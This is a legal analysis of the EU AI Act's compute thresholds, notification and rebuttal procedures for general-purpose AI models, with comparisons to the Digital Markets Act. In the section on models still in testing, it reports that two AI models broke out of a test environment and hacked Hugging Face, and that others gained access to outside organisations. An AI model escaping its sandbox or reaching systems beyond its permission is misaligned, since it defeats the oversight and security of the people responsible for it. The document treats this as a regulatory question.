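When another company modifies a model, the European Commission treats that company, the "downstream modifier", as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under paragraph 63, a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute indicates such a change. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

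The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. Training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would therefore treat large and small models differently.

Many modifiers will not know the original model's training compute, because the developer has not published it. If they cannot estimate it either, they use a third of the applicable threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, describes the rule and the fallback in the same way. For the largest models, the fallback is much stricter than the main rule. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows this can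 use 3.3 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, ten times as much as one that has to use the fallback.

When the original model has systemic risk and the modifier exceeds the compute limit, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

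The Commission currently expects few companies to reach the threshold. In its General FAQ, it presents this as the purpose of the rule, since a high threshold lets most developers fine-tune models without becoming providers. But compute is a poor guide to some changes in risk. Someone could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests using a tiny fraction of its original compute. This might well be a significant change in systemic risk under paragraph 62, but it would not meet the indicator in paragraph 63. The Joint Research Centre's series includes a separate study on classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour, which would address the problem more directly.

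The final guidelines also dropped a safeguard that the AI Office had proposed in the draft alongside fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifiers. Under this safeguard, a modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original model was below 10^25 FLOP but the original and the modification together exceeded it, provided that the modifier knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk.

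If a modifier uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the draft would have covered. Under the final rule, the modifier would normally not become a provider, because the modification used only 22% of the original model's compute, and the original provider never exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still argue that a particular modification caused a significant change, or designate the model, but neither happens automatically.

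### How the draft and the outside experts would have counted

The AI Office's draft and the Joint Research Centre's external study differ from the final annex on several other points.

| | AI Office draft, April 2025 | *Training Compute Thresholds* | Final annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Count it, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical | Leave it out if the data is reusable for other models | Count it, including discarded data |
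| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Add up their compute | Count only the largest | Add up their compute |
| Training a distillation teacher | No rule | Leave it out if the teacher no longer changes | Leave it out |
| Choice of method | Either formula | Both formulas, then an average | Any method |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% | Minor techniques totalling less than 20% of compute | 30% of the reported estimate |

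Erben and colleagues argue that making synthetic data resembles collecting human-written text, because the data set keeps its value after training and can help to train other models. They also want the rules to treat companies that make synthetic data the same as companies that buy it. But they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Given that recital, the Commission could hardly have gone further than its exception for public data. Under the final rule, the compute used to generate bought data counts if the data is private, though the buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded.

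The two approaches can give very different totals for mixtures of experts. If a developer combines ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, the total is 10^26 under the final annex, while Erben and colleagues would count 10^25. They argue that combining models mostly reuses their existing abilities. They admit that their approach could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's approach prevents this but may overstate what the combined model can do.

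Erben and colleagues also make a good case for requiring both formulas, because a large gap between the two results could reveal a mistake or an attempt to undercount. The average gap they found, a factor of 1.4, is wider than the Commission's 30% margin, so a provider near the threshold may be able to choose a method that puts its model above or below it. Averaging the two results would reduce this problem, although the study recommends the geometric mean in its main text and the harmonic mean in its annex.

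### The distillation exclusion

Distillation is the most contestable item on the Commission's list, because it can transfer abilities from a model trained with a great deal of compute to one trained with much less. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 800 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student model with 50 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total excludes the teacher's 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, however much the student learns from the teacher.

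The European Commission gives no reason for this exclusion in the annex, and its General FAQ does not discuss distillation. A reasonable argument for it is that a teacher can have dozens of students, some small enough to run on a phone. Counting the teacher's full compute toward each student would extend the presumption to many models that are far from the most advanced, and their providers would all have to file rebuttals.

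The argument against it is that compute then stops tracking capability. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment with synthetic data, a close relative of distillation, in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used only about 2% of the original compute. They add that small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones across different subjects. A student model may therefore match its teacher on one test and still be much less capable in general. They list how to attribute compute in distillation among the challenges that their guidance leaves open.

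The exclusion may also be narrower than it looks. Paragraph 122 exempts the compute used to *train* the parent model but does not mention the compute used to run it. If the parent model's outputs are private, the compute used to generate them seems to fall under the rule on synthetic data, or at least under the general rule. Erben and colleagues would also count this compute.

This matters a great deal for some forms of distillation. In one common form, the teacher processes every token that the student trains on, so the student can copy its predictions. In the example, that takes 2 × (800 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12), or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and raises the student's total to 1.9 × 10^25, over the threshold. But if the teacher only generates 10 billion tokens of model answers for fine-tuning, running it adds just 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the total barely changes. A company that uses a competitor's model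 over the internet may not know how many parameters the teacher has, so it would have to guess.

Lawyers have read the rules on distillation differently. Technology's Legal Edge says that the original model's compute counts towards distilled and quantised versions, so smaller variants of a general-purpose model are also general-purpose. This reading is fair for quantisation, which stores an existing model's weights at lower precision, but it conflicts with paragraph 122 when applied to distillation.

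The broad notion of a model in paragraph 23 may explain the discrepancy. The Commission mentions distillation there as one of the techniques that make models hard to separate, and says that whatever a provider develops from its pre-training run remains the same model. On that reading, a provider's distilled version of its own model shares the original's classification, regardless of its own compute total. A student model with its own large pre-training run would more naturally be a new model, with its own count. The Commission does not say which reading applies when a student has both a teacher and its own pre-training run.

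The exclusion has its greatest effect when one company distils another's model. The lifecycle rule covers only development by the student's provider or on its behalf, so it does not cover the other company's development of the teacher. The rule on modifiers does not obviously apply either, because the student's developer has copied the teacher's behaviour without changing the teacher's weights.

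## Notification, decision and legal effect

A compute estimate above 10^25 FLOP has legal consequences before training begins. Suppose a company plans a dense language model with 300 billion parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. Training will take about 2.34 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 68 days on ten thousand chips that each average 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The company approves the plan on 1 February and starts training on 1 March. The run will pass 10^25 FLOP around 30 March, and the company hopes to release the model in September.

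### Notifying before the run

Under Article 52(1), the two weeks for notifying start when the model meets the requirement of high-impact capabilities or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For example, a company that learns on 1 February that its model will meet the requirement has until 15 February to notify, even if the model won't meet it until six weeks after that deadline. In paragraph 31 of its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to estimate their cumulative compute before starting the large pre-training run.

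What counts as knowing is less clear. A company might say that its plan was only provisional until the run began, which would move the deadline to 15 March. The Commission also uses a looser test than the Act. It says a notification may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. A company that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and to extend the run if early results are good, doesn't know that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it might well think this reasonably likely. A cautious company would notify the Commission, though the guidelines have no procedure for withdrawing a notification if the run then stops early.

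A provider that estimates its training compute will stay below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, though it should keep monitoring its compute. If it later decides to use enough additional compute to cross the threshold, the two-week notification period starts from that decision, because that is when the provider knows the threshold will be met.

The notification itself can be short. Paragraph 32 asks in particular for:

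- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information

Rounding to two significant figures means that a company with an estimate of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission but reports 1.0 × 10^25, which on its face is not above the threshold.

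Providers send the notification through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. An authorised representative can file for a provider that has one, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a European Commission web page that accompanies the guidelines. Providers also use EU SEND to report serious incidents and request reassessment.

If the company accepts the classification, the procedure ends there, without a Commission decision.

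### How the Commission handles a rebuttal

A company that disagrees has to present its arguments with the notification. The model in the example does not exist yet in February, so the company would have to argue from forecasts of its capabilities.

Under paragraph 36, the Commission assesses the provider's arguments and accepts or rejects them in a decision that gives reasons. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can then respond and has a right to see the Commission's file, apart from confidential material and business secrets. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers good administration in general.

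Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. Article 41 of the Charter requires EU institutions to handle people's affairs within a reasonable time, but a company planning a September release can't tell from that when the decision will come. The guidelines also don't specify how long a provider has to answer the draft.

The rules for fines are much more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to comment on preliminary findings and sets out who may see which documents. For example, outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the unredacted file under a confidentiality agreement, while the company gets redacted versions. The regulation covers only evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, so these rules do not apply to a rebuttal, though the Commission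 may follow similar practices there.

### What each decision changes

| Decision | When the extra duties apply | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Commission rejects the rebuttal | From when the model met the capability condition | The provider can go to court |
| Commission accepts the rebuttal | Until it informs the provider | The provider must notify again if the facts change |
| Commission designates a model whose provider failed to notify | From when the model met the capability condition | The Commission can fine the provider, which can go to court |
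| Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | From when it informs the provider | The provider can go to court, or ask for reassessment after six months |

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the duties. In the example, the presumption applies from about 30 March. If the Commission rejects the arguments in October, the company will have had the duties for more than six months, including the weeks around the September release.

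If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider of its decision (paragraph 42). A company whose duties began in March and whose arguments are accepted in October therefore still had those duties in between. This is hard to reconcile with Article 51 if the company showed that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, because such a model never met the condition and was only presumed to meet it. The Commission could reply that a presumption holds until it is rebutted, and that providers would otherwise have a reason to ignore the duties while they wait. A court could accept either view. In practice, the question matters mostly to a company that did not comply while it waited, and the Commission would look petty if it fined that company after accepting its arguments.

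After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision changes substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Suppose the Commission accepts that a model is well behind the leaders at programming and science. If the provider then improves the model greatly with reinforcement learning, it has to tell the Commission, which may turn the acceptance into a rejection. The Commission can also designate the same model later under Annex XIII, for instance because the model has gained a very large number of users.

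### Designation and reassessment

Designation is harsher when the provider failed to notify, because its duties are backdated and it may be fined. The provider may also lose its chance to file a rebuttal, because Article 52(2) allows one only "with its notification". It could still defend itself before the Commission designated the model, though it would also have to explain why it had not notified. The Charter gives a company the right to be heard before any individual decision against it.

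The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation under Annex XIII, has only recently become active. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published at the end of July, states that the panel's 60 independent experts had recently held their first meeting.

A provider must wait six months after an Annex XIII designation before requesting reassessment, and another six months each time the Commission maintains the designation. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March, the provider can first request reassessment on 1 September. If the Commission reassesses the model and decides on 1 December to keep the designation, the provider can next request reassessment on 1 June.

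The Commission must take a provider's request for reassessment into account and "may decide to reassess" the model, but it doesn't have to. The request must also give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". For example, the provider might show that newer models are now more capable than its own, or that most of its users have left. A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer, so it has to challenge the decision in court.

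### Review by the EU courts

The guidelines say little about challenging a decision in court, so the general rules of EU law apply. A company has two months after the Commission notifies it of a decision to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul it. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it, so the company would normally have to carry out the duties in the meantime.

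EU judges generally allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments and look for clear errors. They review procedure and legal interpretation more strictly. A provider would therefore probably do better to argue that the Commission misread "high-impact capabilities" than that it misjudged a set of benchmark scores.

A provider that notifies the Commission without submitting a rebuttal gets no decision, so it has nothing to challenge in court. A provider that wants a court ruling on Article 51 therefore has some reason to submit a rebuttal even if it expects the Commission to reject it, because it could then challenge the rejection without waiting for a fine.

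### No public list so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information, but sets no date for the first version. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the rules began to apply, the Commission does not appear to have published one. No rebuttal or designation is publicly known either. Providers may have filed rebuttals without the public knowing, because the filings are confidential and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on them.

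The AI Office seems to know which providers it regards as having models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that these providers received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, so he is well placed to know, though he also has an interest in telling companies that they need to prepare. OpenAI has also filed a serious incident report with the Commission. The Act requires such reports only for models with systemic risk, so OpenAI presumably places at least some of its models in that category.

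A list would still help companies that build products on a model check whether its provider has the extra duties, and help researchers assess whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold captures the right models. Trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding the whole list. An entry would reveal little except that a model had probably passed a known threshold, which outsiders can often estimate anyway.

### The first information requests

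The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, the month they began, by sending model providers formal requests for information. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August. The summary of Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives 29 August, but the main text says that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that day. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported an interview in which Virkkunen had discussed the requests.

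The requests had two strands. For developers of some of the most advanced models, Virkkunen told Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

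The other strand was about copyright and went to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data and some that had not answered informal questions.

In its requests, the AI Office seems to have largely assumed that providers had already classified their models, rather than asking about it. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked by now whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. The public accounts don't describe any questions about compute totals, but a company that had never estimated its compute would still have to explain why it had answered only as an ordinary provider.

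Virkkunen said in August that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. In mid-September, Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they had gone mainly to companies without such contact, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. In October, Virkkunen said that the recipients included both companies and several unnamed Chinese ones, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs in August or later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says that the AI Office wrote to the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

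An information request is the mildest of the Commission's formal powers. Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it. The Commission can also test a model itself or order measures up to a recall. Cornelißen notes that before ordering such measures, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

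The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and gives the Commission fairly strong powers to test models. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights and source code, and for any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't see what the testers are doing. In urgent cases, if the Commission has initial evidence of an infringement, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

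### Models that are still in testing

The security strand followed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes how two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews (2026), in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing.

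Huxiu sets out the case that the duties in Chapter V may not apply until a model is released. The case rests partly on the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes pre-release research models. In addition, a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

The same argument is weak when applied to notification before training, because Article 52(1) covers models that *will* meet the requirement. A duty to notify early would make little sense if it began only at release.

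The argument is stronger for the other duties, because recitals 114 and 115 refer to risk mitigation and cybersecurity along a model's entire lifecycle, and the Commission interprets that lifecycle broadly. If the models that attacked Hugging Face were versions of ones already available in the EU, the Commission could apply the duties to them without much difficulty. Applying them to a model from a new pre-training run would be harder. It would be harder still for a model that the company never releases, because that model would never have a "provider" in the Act's sense. In the example, this leaves some doubt about whether the duties apply between 30 March and September, when the company has notified the Commission of the model but nobody outside the company can use it.

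### Who does the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36, and Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI says only about 35 people work on enforcement. Stan's and Touzet's figures probably each refer to one of these two teams.

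The Commission wants 38 more posts for enforcement, which would enlarge the Office by about a quarter. The Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) describes the expansion as already happening, but Soares reports that the posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Touzet wants the Office to concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That becomes harder as rebuttals increase, because staff must assess each one and answer it in a reasoned decision. If many mediocre models cross 10^25 FLOP, the Office could spend much of its time on the least concerning models.

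Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, became the Office's lead scientific adviser in 2026 and supports its work on testing models. The Office has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. The channel could be especially useful for notification, because the compute total comes from the provider's own records, and an employee may be the only person who can tell the Commission that the figure is wrong.

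## What a rebuttal must show

A provider disputing its model's classification relies mainly on the arguments it files with its notification. Article 52(2) of the AI Act requires these to be "sufficiently substantiated" and to show that, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", the model presents no systemic risks. The Act doesn't list the evidence a provider needs or give an example of a model that would qualify. The European Commission provides some of this detail in paragraphs 33 to 40 of its guidelines.

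### Capability arguments and no-risk arguments

A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, so the compute presumption is wrong about it (a *capability argument*). Or it can accept that the model is among the most advanced but deny that it presents any systemic risk (a *no-risk argument*).

Only the no-risk argument fits the wording of Article 52(2) well. The provision applies to a model that "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, a provider would have to admit that its model has these capabilities before it could contest the model's classification.

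The Commission avoids this result in paragraph 34 by relying on the definition of systemic risk, under which only a model with high-impact capabilities can present such a risk. A provider that shows its model lacks those capabilities has therefore also shown that the model poses no systemic risk.

This reading of Article 52(2) is generous and sensible. The 10^25 FLOP rule is a presumption under the Act, and Article 52(2) is the only procedure for rebutting it. In practice, most rebuttals will probably be about capabilities, because a company can measure how its model compares with others much more easily than it can prove the absence of a risk.

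### The evidence for a capability argument

The provider has the burden of producing evidence (paragraph 34), so its rebuttal fails if the evidence is inconclusive, and the Commission doesn't have to test the model itself.

In paragraph 35, the Commission says that providers should include the information they have, at the time of notification, about the model's achieved or expected capabilities. This can take the form of benchmark results. If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider can forecast them, "for example based on scaling analyses". The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to add anything else that may bear on capabilities, such as:

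- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selects and processes its data
- the training techniques
- the input and output modalities
- the tools the model is expected to use
- the expected context length, meaning how much text the model can take in at once

A scaling analysis starts with several small models that share the planned model's design. The developer trains each one with a different amount of compute and measures its *loss*, which is its average error when predicting text it has not seen before. The results usually lie close to a curve of this form:

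L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

- **L** is the loss.
- **C** is the training compute.
- **E** is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used.
- **A** and **α** are constants that the developer estimates from the small models.

The developer extends the curve to the planned compute, reads off the expected loss, and then has to convert that loss into benchmark scores. The conversion is less reliable because loss tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, while a model's score on a hard test can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

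A provider that leaves out the "strongly advised" information breaks no rule, but it will struggle to rebut the presumption, because an official who doesn't know a model's size or training data has little basis for checking a forecast. Contesting the classification therefore means disclosing far more than accepting it, since an ordinary notification needs only a compute figure and an explanation of the estimate. Some companies may accept the classification to keep their training methods secret.

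When the Commission assesses a rebuttal, it also considers how well the model's compute indicates that it is among the most advanced models, and how far that compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (paragraph 39). A provider whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore in a better position than one whose model used 5 × 10^26. Considering compute here is reasonable as one factor among several, though slightly circular, because the provider is trying to show that compute is misleading in its case. A model with fifty times the threshold compute is much more likely to be near the frontier, so its provider should need better evidence to show that it isn't.

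The Commission doesn't name benchmarks or comparison models. It also doesn't specify test conditions, although a model can score much higher when it is allowed to run code or reason at length before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal for the Joint Research Centre includes weighted benchmarks and a reference model, which would fill some of these gaps, but the Commission did not incorporate the proposal into the guidelines.

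The comparison date is a little clearer. Paragraph 39 refers to whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". A company that notifies in February about a model it will release in September apparently has to compare it with the leading models in February. This works against the provider, because a model that only equals those models would fail the test even though it may be well behind by September.

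### What the April 2025 draft left out

The AI Office's consultation draft covered when to notify and how to report compute, but not what a provider could argue under Article 52(2), what evidence it would need or whether mitigations would count. Respondents therefore had no proposed text on these points to criticise. That is unfortunate, because the word "manifestly" and the exclusion of mitigations are among the parts of the guidelines that providers are most likely to dispute.

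Under the draft, a provider could rebut the lower threshold's presumption that its model was general-purpose by pointing to the model's modality or the special nature of its training data. The draft gave the example of a model trained only on code. In the final version, the Commission replaced that presumption with an indicative criterion.

The AI Office also wrote in the draft that benchmarks were "still too immature" to provide reliable criteria for classifying a model as general-purpose. Three months later, the Commission made benchmark results the main evidence for a capability argument. The two positions are compatible because comparing a model with the leaders on a few hard tests is easier than measuring how general it is. Still, if the Commission dismisses a provider's scores as unreliable, the provider might reasonably ask what other evidence it should have submitted.

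### Why mitigations do not count

In paragraph 40 of its guidance, the Commission says that mitigations, whether already adopted or only planned, are "not suitable grounds" for excluding a model. A company with one of the world's most capable models therefore cannot get it excluded by arguing that the model refuses dangerous requests, that filters check its answers, or that the company bans users who misuse it. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can, however, use the same measures to meet its duties under Article 55.

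Excluding mitigations from the rebuttal makes sense because mitigating systemic risk is one of the duties that come with classification. If a company could be exempted for good mitigations, it would no longer have to test them, report incidents or protect the model's weights, and it could weaken its filters later. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without the company's filters, and a small amount of extra training can remove its refusals.

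The guidance is less clear about what counts as a mitigation. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data, so that the model never learns much about viruses. This is a safety measure, but it also changes what the model can do, and Article 52(2) refers to the model's "specific characteristics". The Commission lists data curation among the information that bears on capabilities. The same filtering could therefore support a capability argument under paragraph 35 but be inadmissible in a no-risk argument under paragraph 40. A workable distinction would be between measures that stop a model from using an ability and measures that leave it without the ability, but the Commission doesn't draw one.

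Without mitigations, a provider has few no-risk arguments left:

- **The model has few users.** Systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market, and a model that only a handful of hospitals use may not have one. But the number of users is a fact about the release, not a characteristic of the model, and it can change quickly. The definition also covers foreseeable harm to public health or safety, which a single user might be able to cause.
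- **The model's strengths are harmless.** A model might be among the most advanced overall because it is excellent at translation, law and history, while knowing little chemistry and being bad at hacking. This comes closest to what Article 52(2) describes. The provider would still have to deal with other risks, such as large-scale manipulation, for which skill with language is exactly what matters.
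- **Equally capable models are already available.** The provider could argue that its model adds no new danger. But Article 3(65) does not ask whether a risk is additional, and if the argument worked, every company except the first to reach a given level could use it.
- **The benefits outweigh the risks.** This doesn't help, because a model can be very useful and still present a systemic risk.

The Commission accepts in paragraph 33 that there "may be cases" in which a model above the threshold, or one with high-impact capabilities, presents no systemic risk. It gives no example, and it is hard to think of a convincing one. This is a legal weakness in its position, because the no-risk argument is the one that the text of Article 52(2) most plainly allows, and judges tend to be suspicious of an interpretation that leaves a provision with almost no effect.

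### A standard borrowed from the Digital Markets Act

Under paragraph 37 of the Commission's guidance, a provider making a capability argument must offer well-supported arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Paragraph 40, which covers no-risk arguments, does not use that word, so those arguments presumably have to meet only the standard in Article 52(2).

The word "manifestly" comes from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), not from Article 52(2) of the AI Act. The DMA is a 2022 EU law that imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. It also uses numerical presumptions, such as the presumption that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company that meets the thresholds can argue with its notification that,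 exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper.

The guidance borrows wording from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Its sentence on the burden of proof, in paragraph 34, is nearly identical to one in recital 23 of the DMA. It even refers to "quantitative thresholds" in the plural, although Article 51(2) of the AI Act contains only one. Under the same recital, the Commission should consider how far a platform's user numbers exceed the thresholds, and paragraph 39 of the guidance takes a similar approach to compute.

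The two procedures differ in some important ways, though.

| | Digital Markets Act | AI Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" | In the law | In the law |
| "Exceptionally" | In the law | In the law |
| "Manifestly" | In the law | Only in the guidelines |
| Deadline for the Commission's decision | 45 working days | None |
| If the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question | The Commission may open a market investigation | No further stage |

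### How the courts have read the standard

The leading case concerns ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued that it was not a gatekeeper, partly because its market value came mainly from China and because many TikTok users also used rival networks. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. The Commission rejected these arguments in September 2023 without opening a market investigation, and ByteDance went to court.

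The General Court of the European Union, in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), dismissed the case. Several of its findings would matter to an AI provider if judges applied them to Article 52(2):

- The standard of proof is high. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. Mere doubts are not enough, and neither is *prima facie* evidence, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight.
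- The company does not have to disprove the presumption once and for all.
- Evidence does not have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to the presumption.
- The Commission can't limit a company to evidence that merely repeats the threshold, because nobody could then rebut the presumption.

The last finding limits how heavily the Commission can rely on compute under paragraph 39. If the Commission rejected every rebuttal for a model well above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of benchmark results, it would turn a rebuttable presumption into a fixed rule.

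ByteDance won some smaller points. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a legal blog post on the case, explains that the General Court found the Commission wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. This did not change the result. The court also refused to consider rebuttal evidence that ByteDance had not first given to the Commission. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a provider will not be able to rely in court on benchmark results it did not first give to the Commission.

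ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which held a hearing in May 2026. On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard, which he describes as requiring arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also thinks that a company must submit all its rebuttal material with its notification. But he says that if its arguments meet the standard, the Commission must open a market investigation, even though the DMA provides only that it "may" do so.

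The opinion doesn't bind the judges and covers only part of the appeal. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the standard could still change.

Another case is more encouraging for providers. In June 2026, the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Facebook Marketplace but upheld its designation of Meta's Messenger. According to kanzlei.biz's *EuG* (2026), a German law firm's page on the judgment, the Commission had not adequately explained why Marketplace was still an important gateway despite later changes to the service. Meta had made changes on 31 July 2023, four weeks after its notification and five weeks before the decision.

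An AI model can change between notification and decision, because the provider may keep training it. The Marketplace ruling suggests that the Commission can't simply ignore what has happened since the notification. This fits the Commission's statement in the Service Desk FAQ that it may consider new information, but not the Advocate General's view that everything must be submitted at the start.

### Does the Commission ask for more than the Act does?

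A provider could reasonably argue that "manifestly" raises the standard for a rebuttal. Article 52(2) closely follows the first part of the DMA's rule, but the legislators left out the parts that contain "manifestly", apparently on purpose.

In the DMA, "manifestly" also separates the arguments the Commission can reject at once from those that deserve a market investigation, because the Commission has to decide quickly. The AI Act sets no deadline that would justify a quick rejection, and it provides no investigation for a company that raises serious but unproven doubts.

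The provider could also cite the Advocate General's opinion. The General Court based its high standard on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly". Schrepel notes that the Advocate General called it "unfortunate" that the court used "exceptionally". If the Court of Justice decides that this word adds nothing to the standard of proof, the high standard will depend on "manifestly" alone, which does not appear in Article 52(2).

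The Commission can reasonably reply that "manifestly" only explains what "sufficiently substantiated" means, and that phrase is in Article 52(2). It can cite the DMA, under which arguments are not sufficiently substantiated *because* they do not manifestly call the presumption into question. It can also point out that the Act expects a provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk. Calling a presumption into question is easier than demonstrating that it is false, so paragraph 37 may be more lenient than the Act.

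The second reply works only if meeting the test in paragraph 37 is enough to rebut the presumption. Under the DMA, a company that meets the same test gets an investigation, in which it still has to prove its case. The Commission's guidelines mention no further step, so the natural reading is that the Commission will accept the rebuttal once the test is met. If it also demanded full proof, it would be asking for more than the Act requires.

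The Commission probably has the better argument on the wording alone, but a court may not give the wording much weight. In ByteDance's case, the Commission had at one point asked for "convincing" evidence, and the General Court looked at the standard the Commission had actually applied rather than the word it had used. An AI provider would likewise do better to show that the Commission ignored strong evidence than to object to how the standard is phrased.

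The missing investigation stage is a bigger problem. Wolters Kluwer's post mentions one service, Samsung's web browser, that the Commission exempted on the basis of the notification alone. Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services and Apple's iMessage got their exemptions only after an investigation, and every company that reached that stage succeeded. The browser company Opera challenged the exemption for Edge and lost, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*. So the DMA's strict initial test has been less harsh in practice than it sounds, because companies with a good but incomplete case got more time to prove it. The AI Act doesn't guarantee providers the same chance, though the Commission could provide it informally by asking follow-up questions before it decides.

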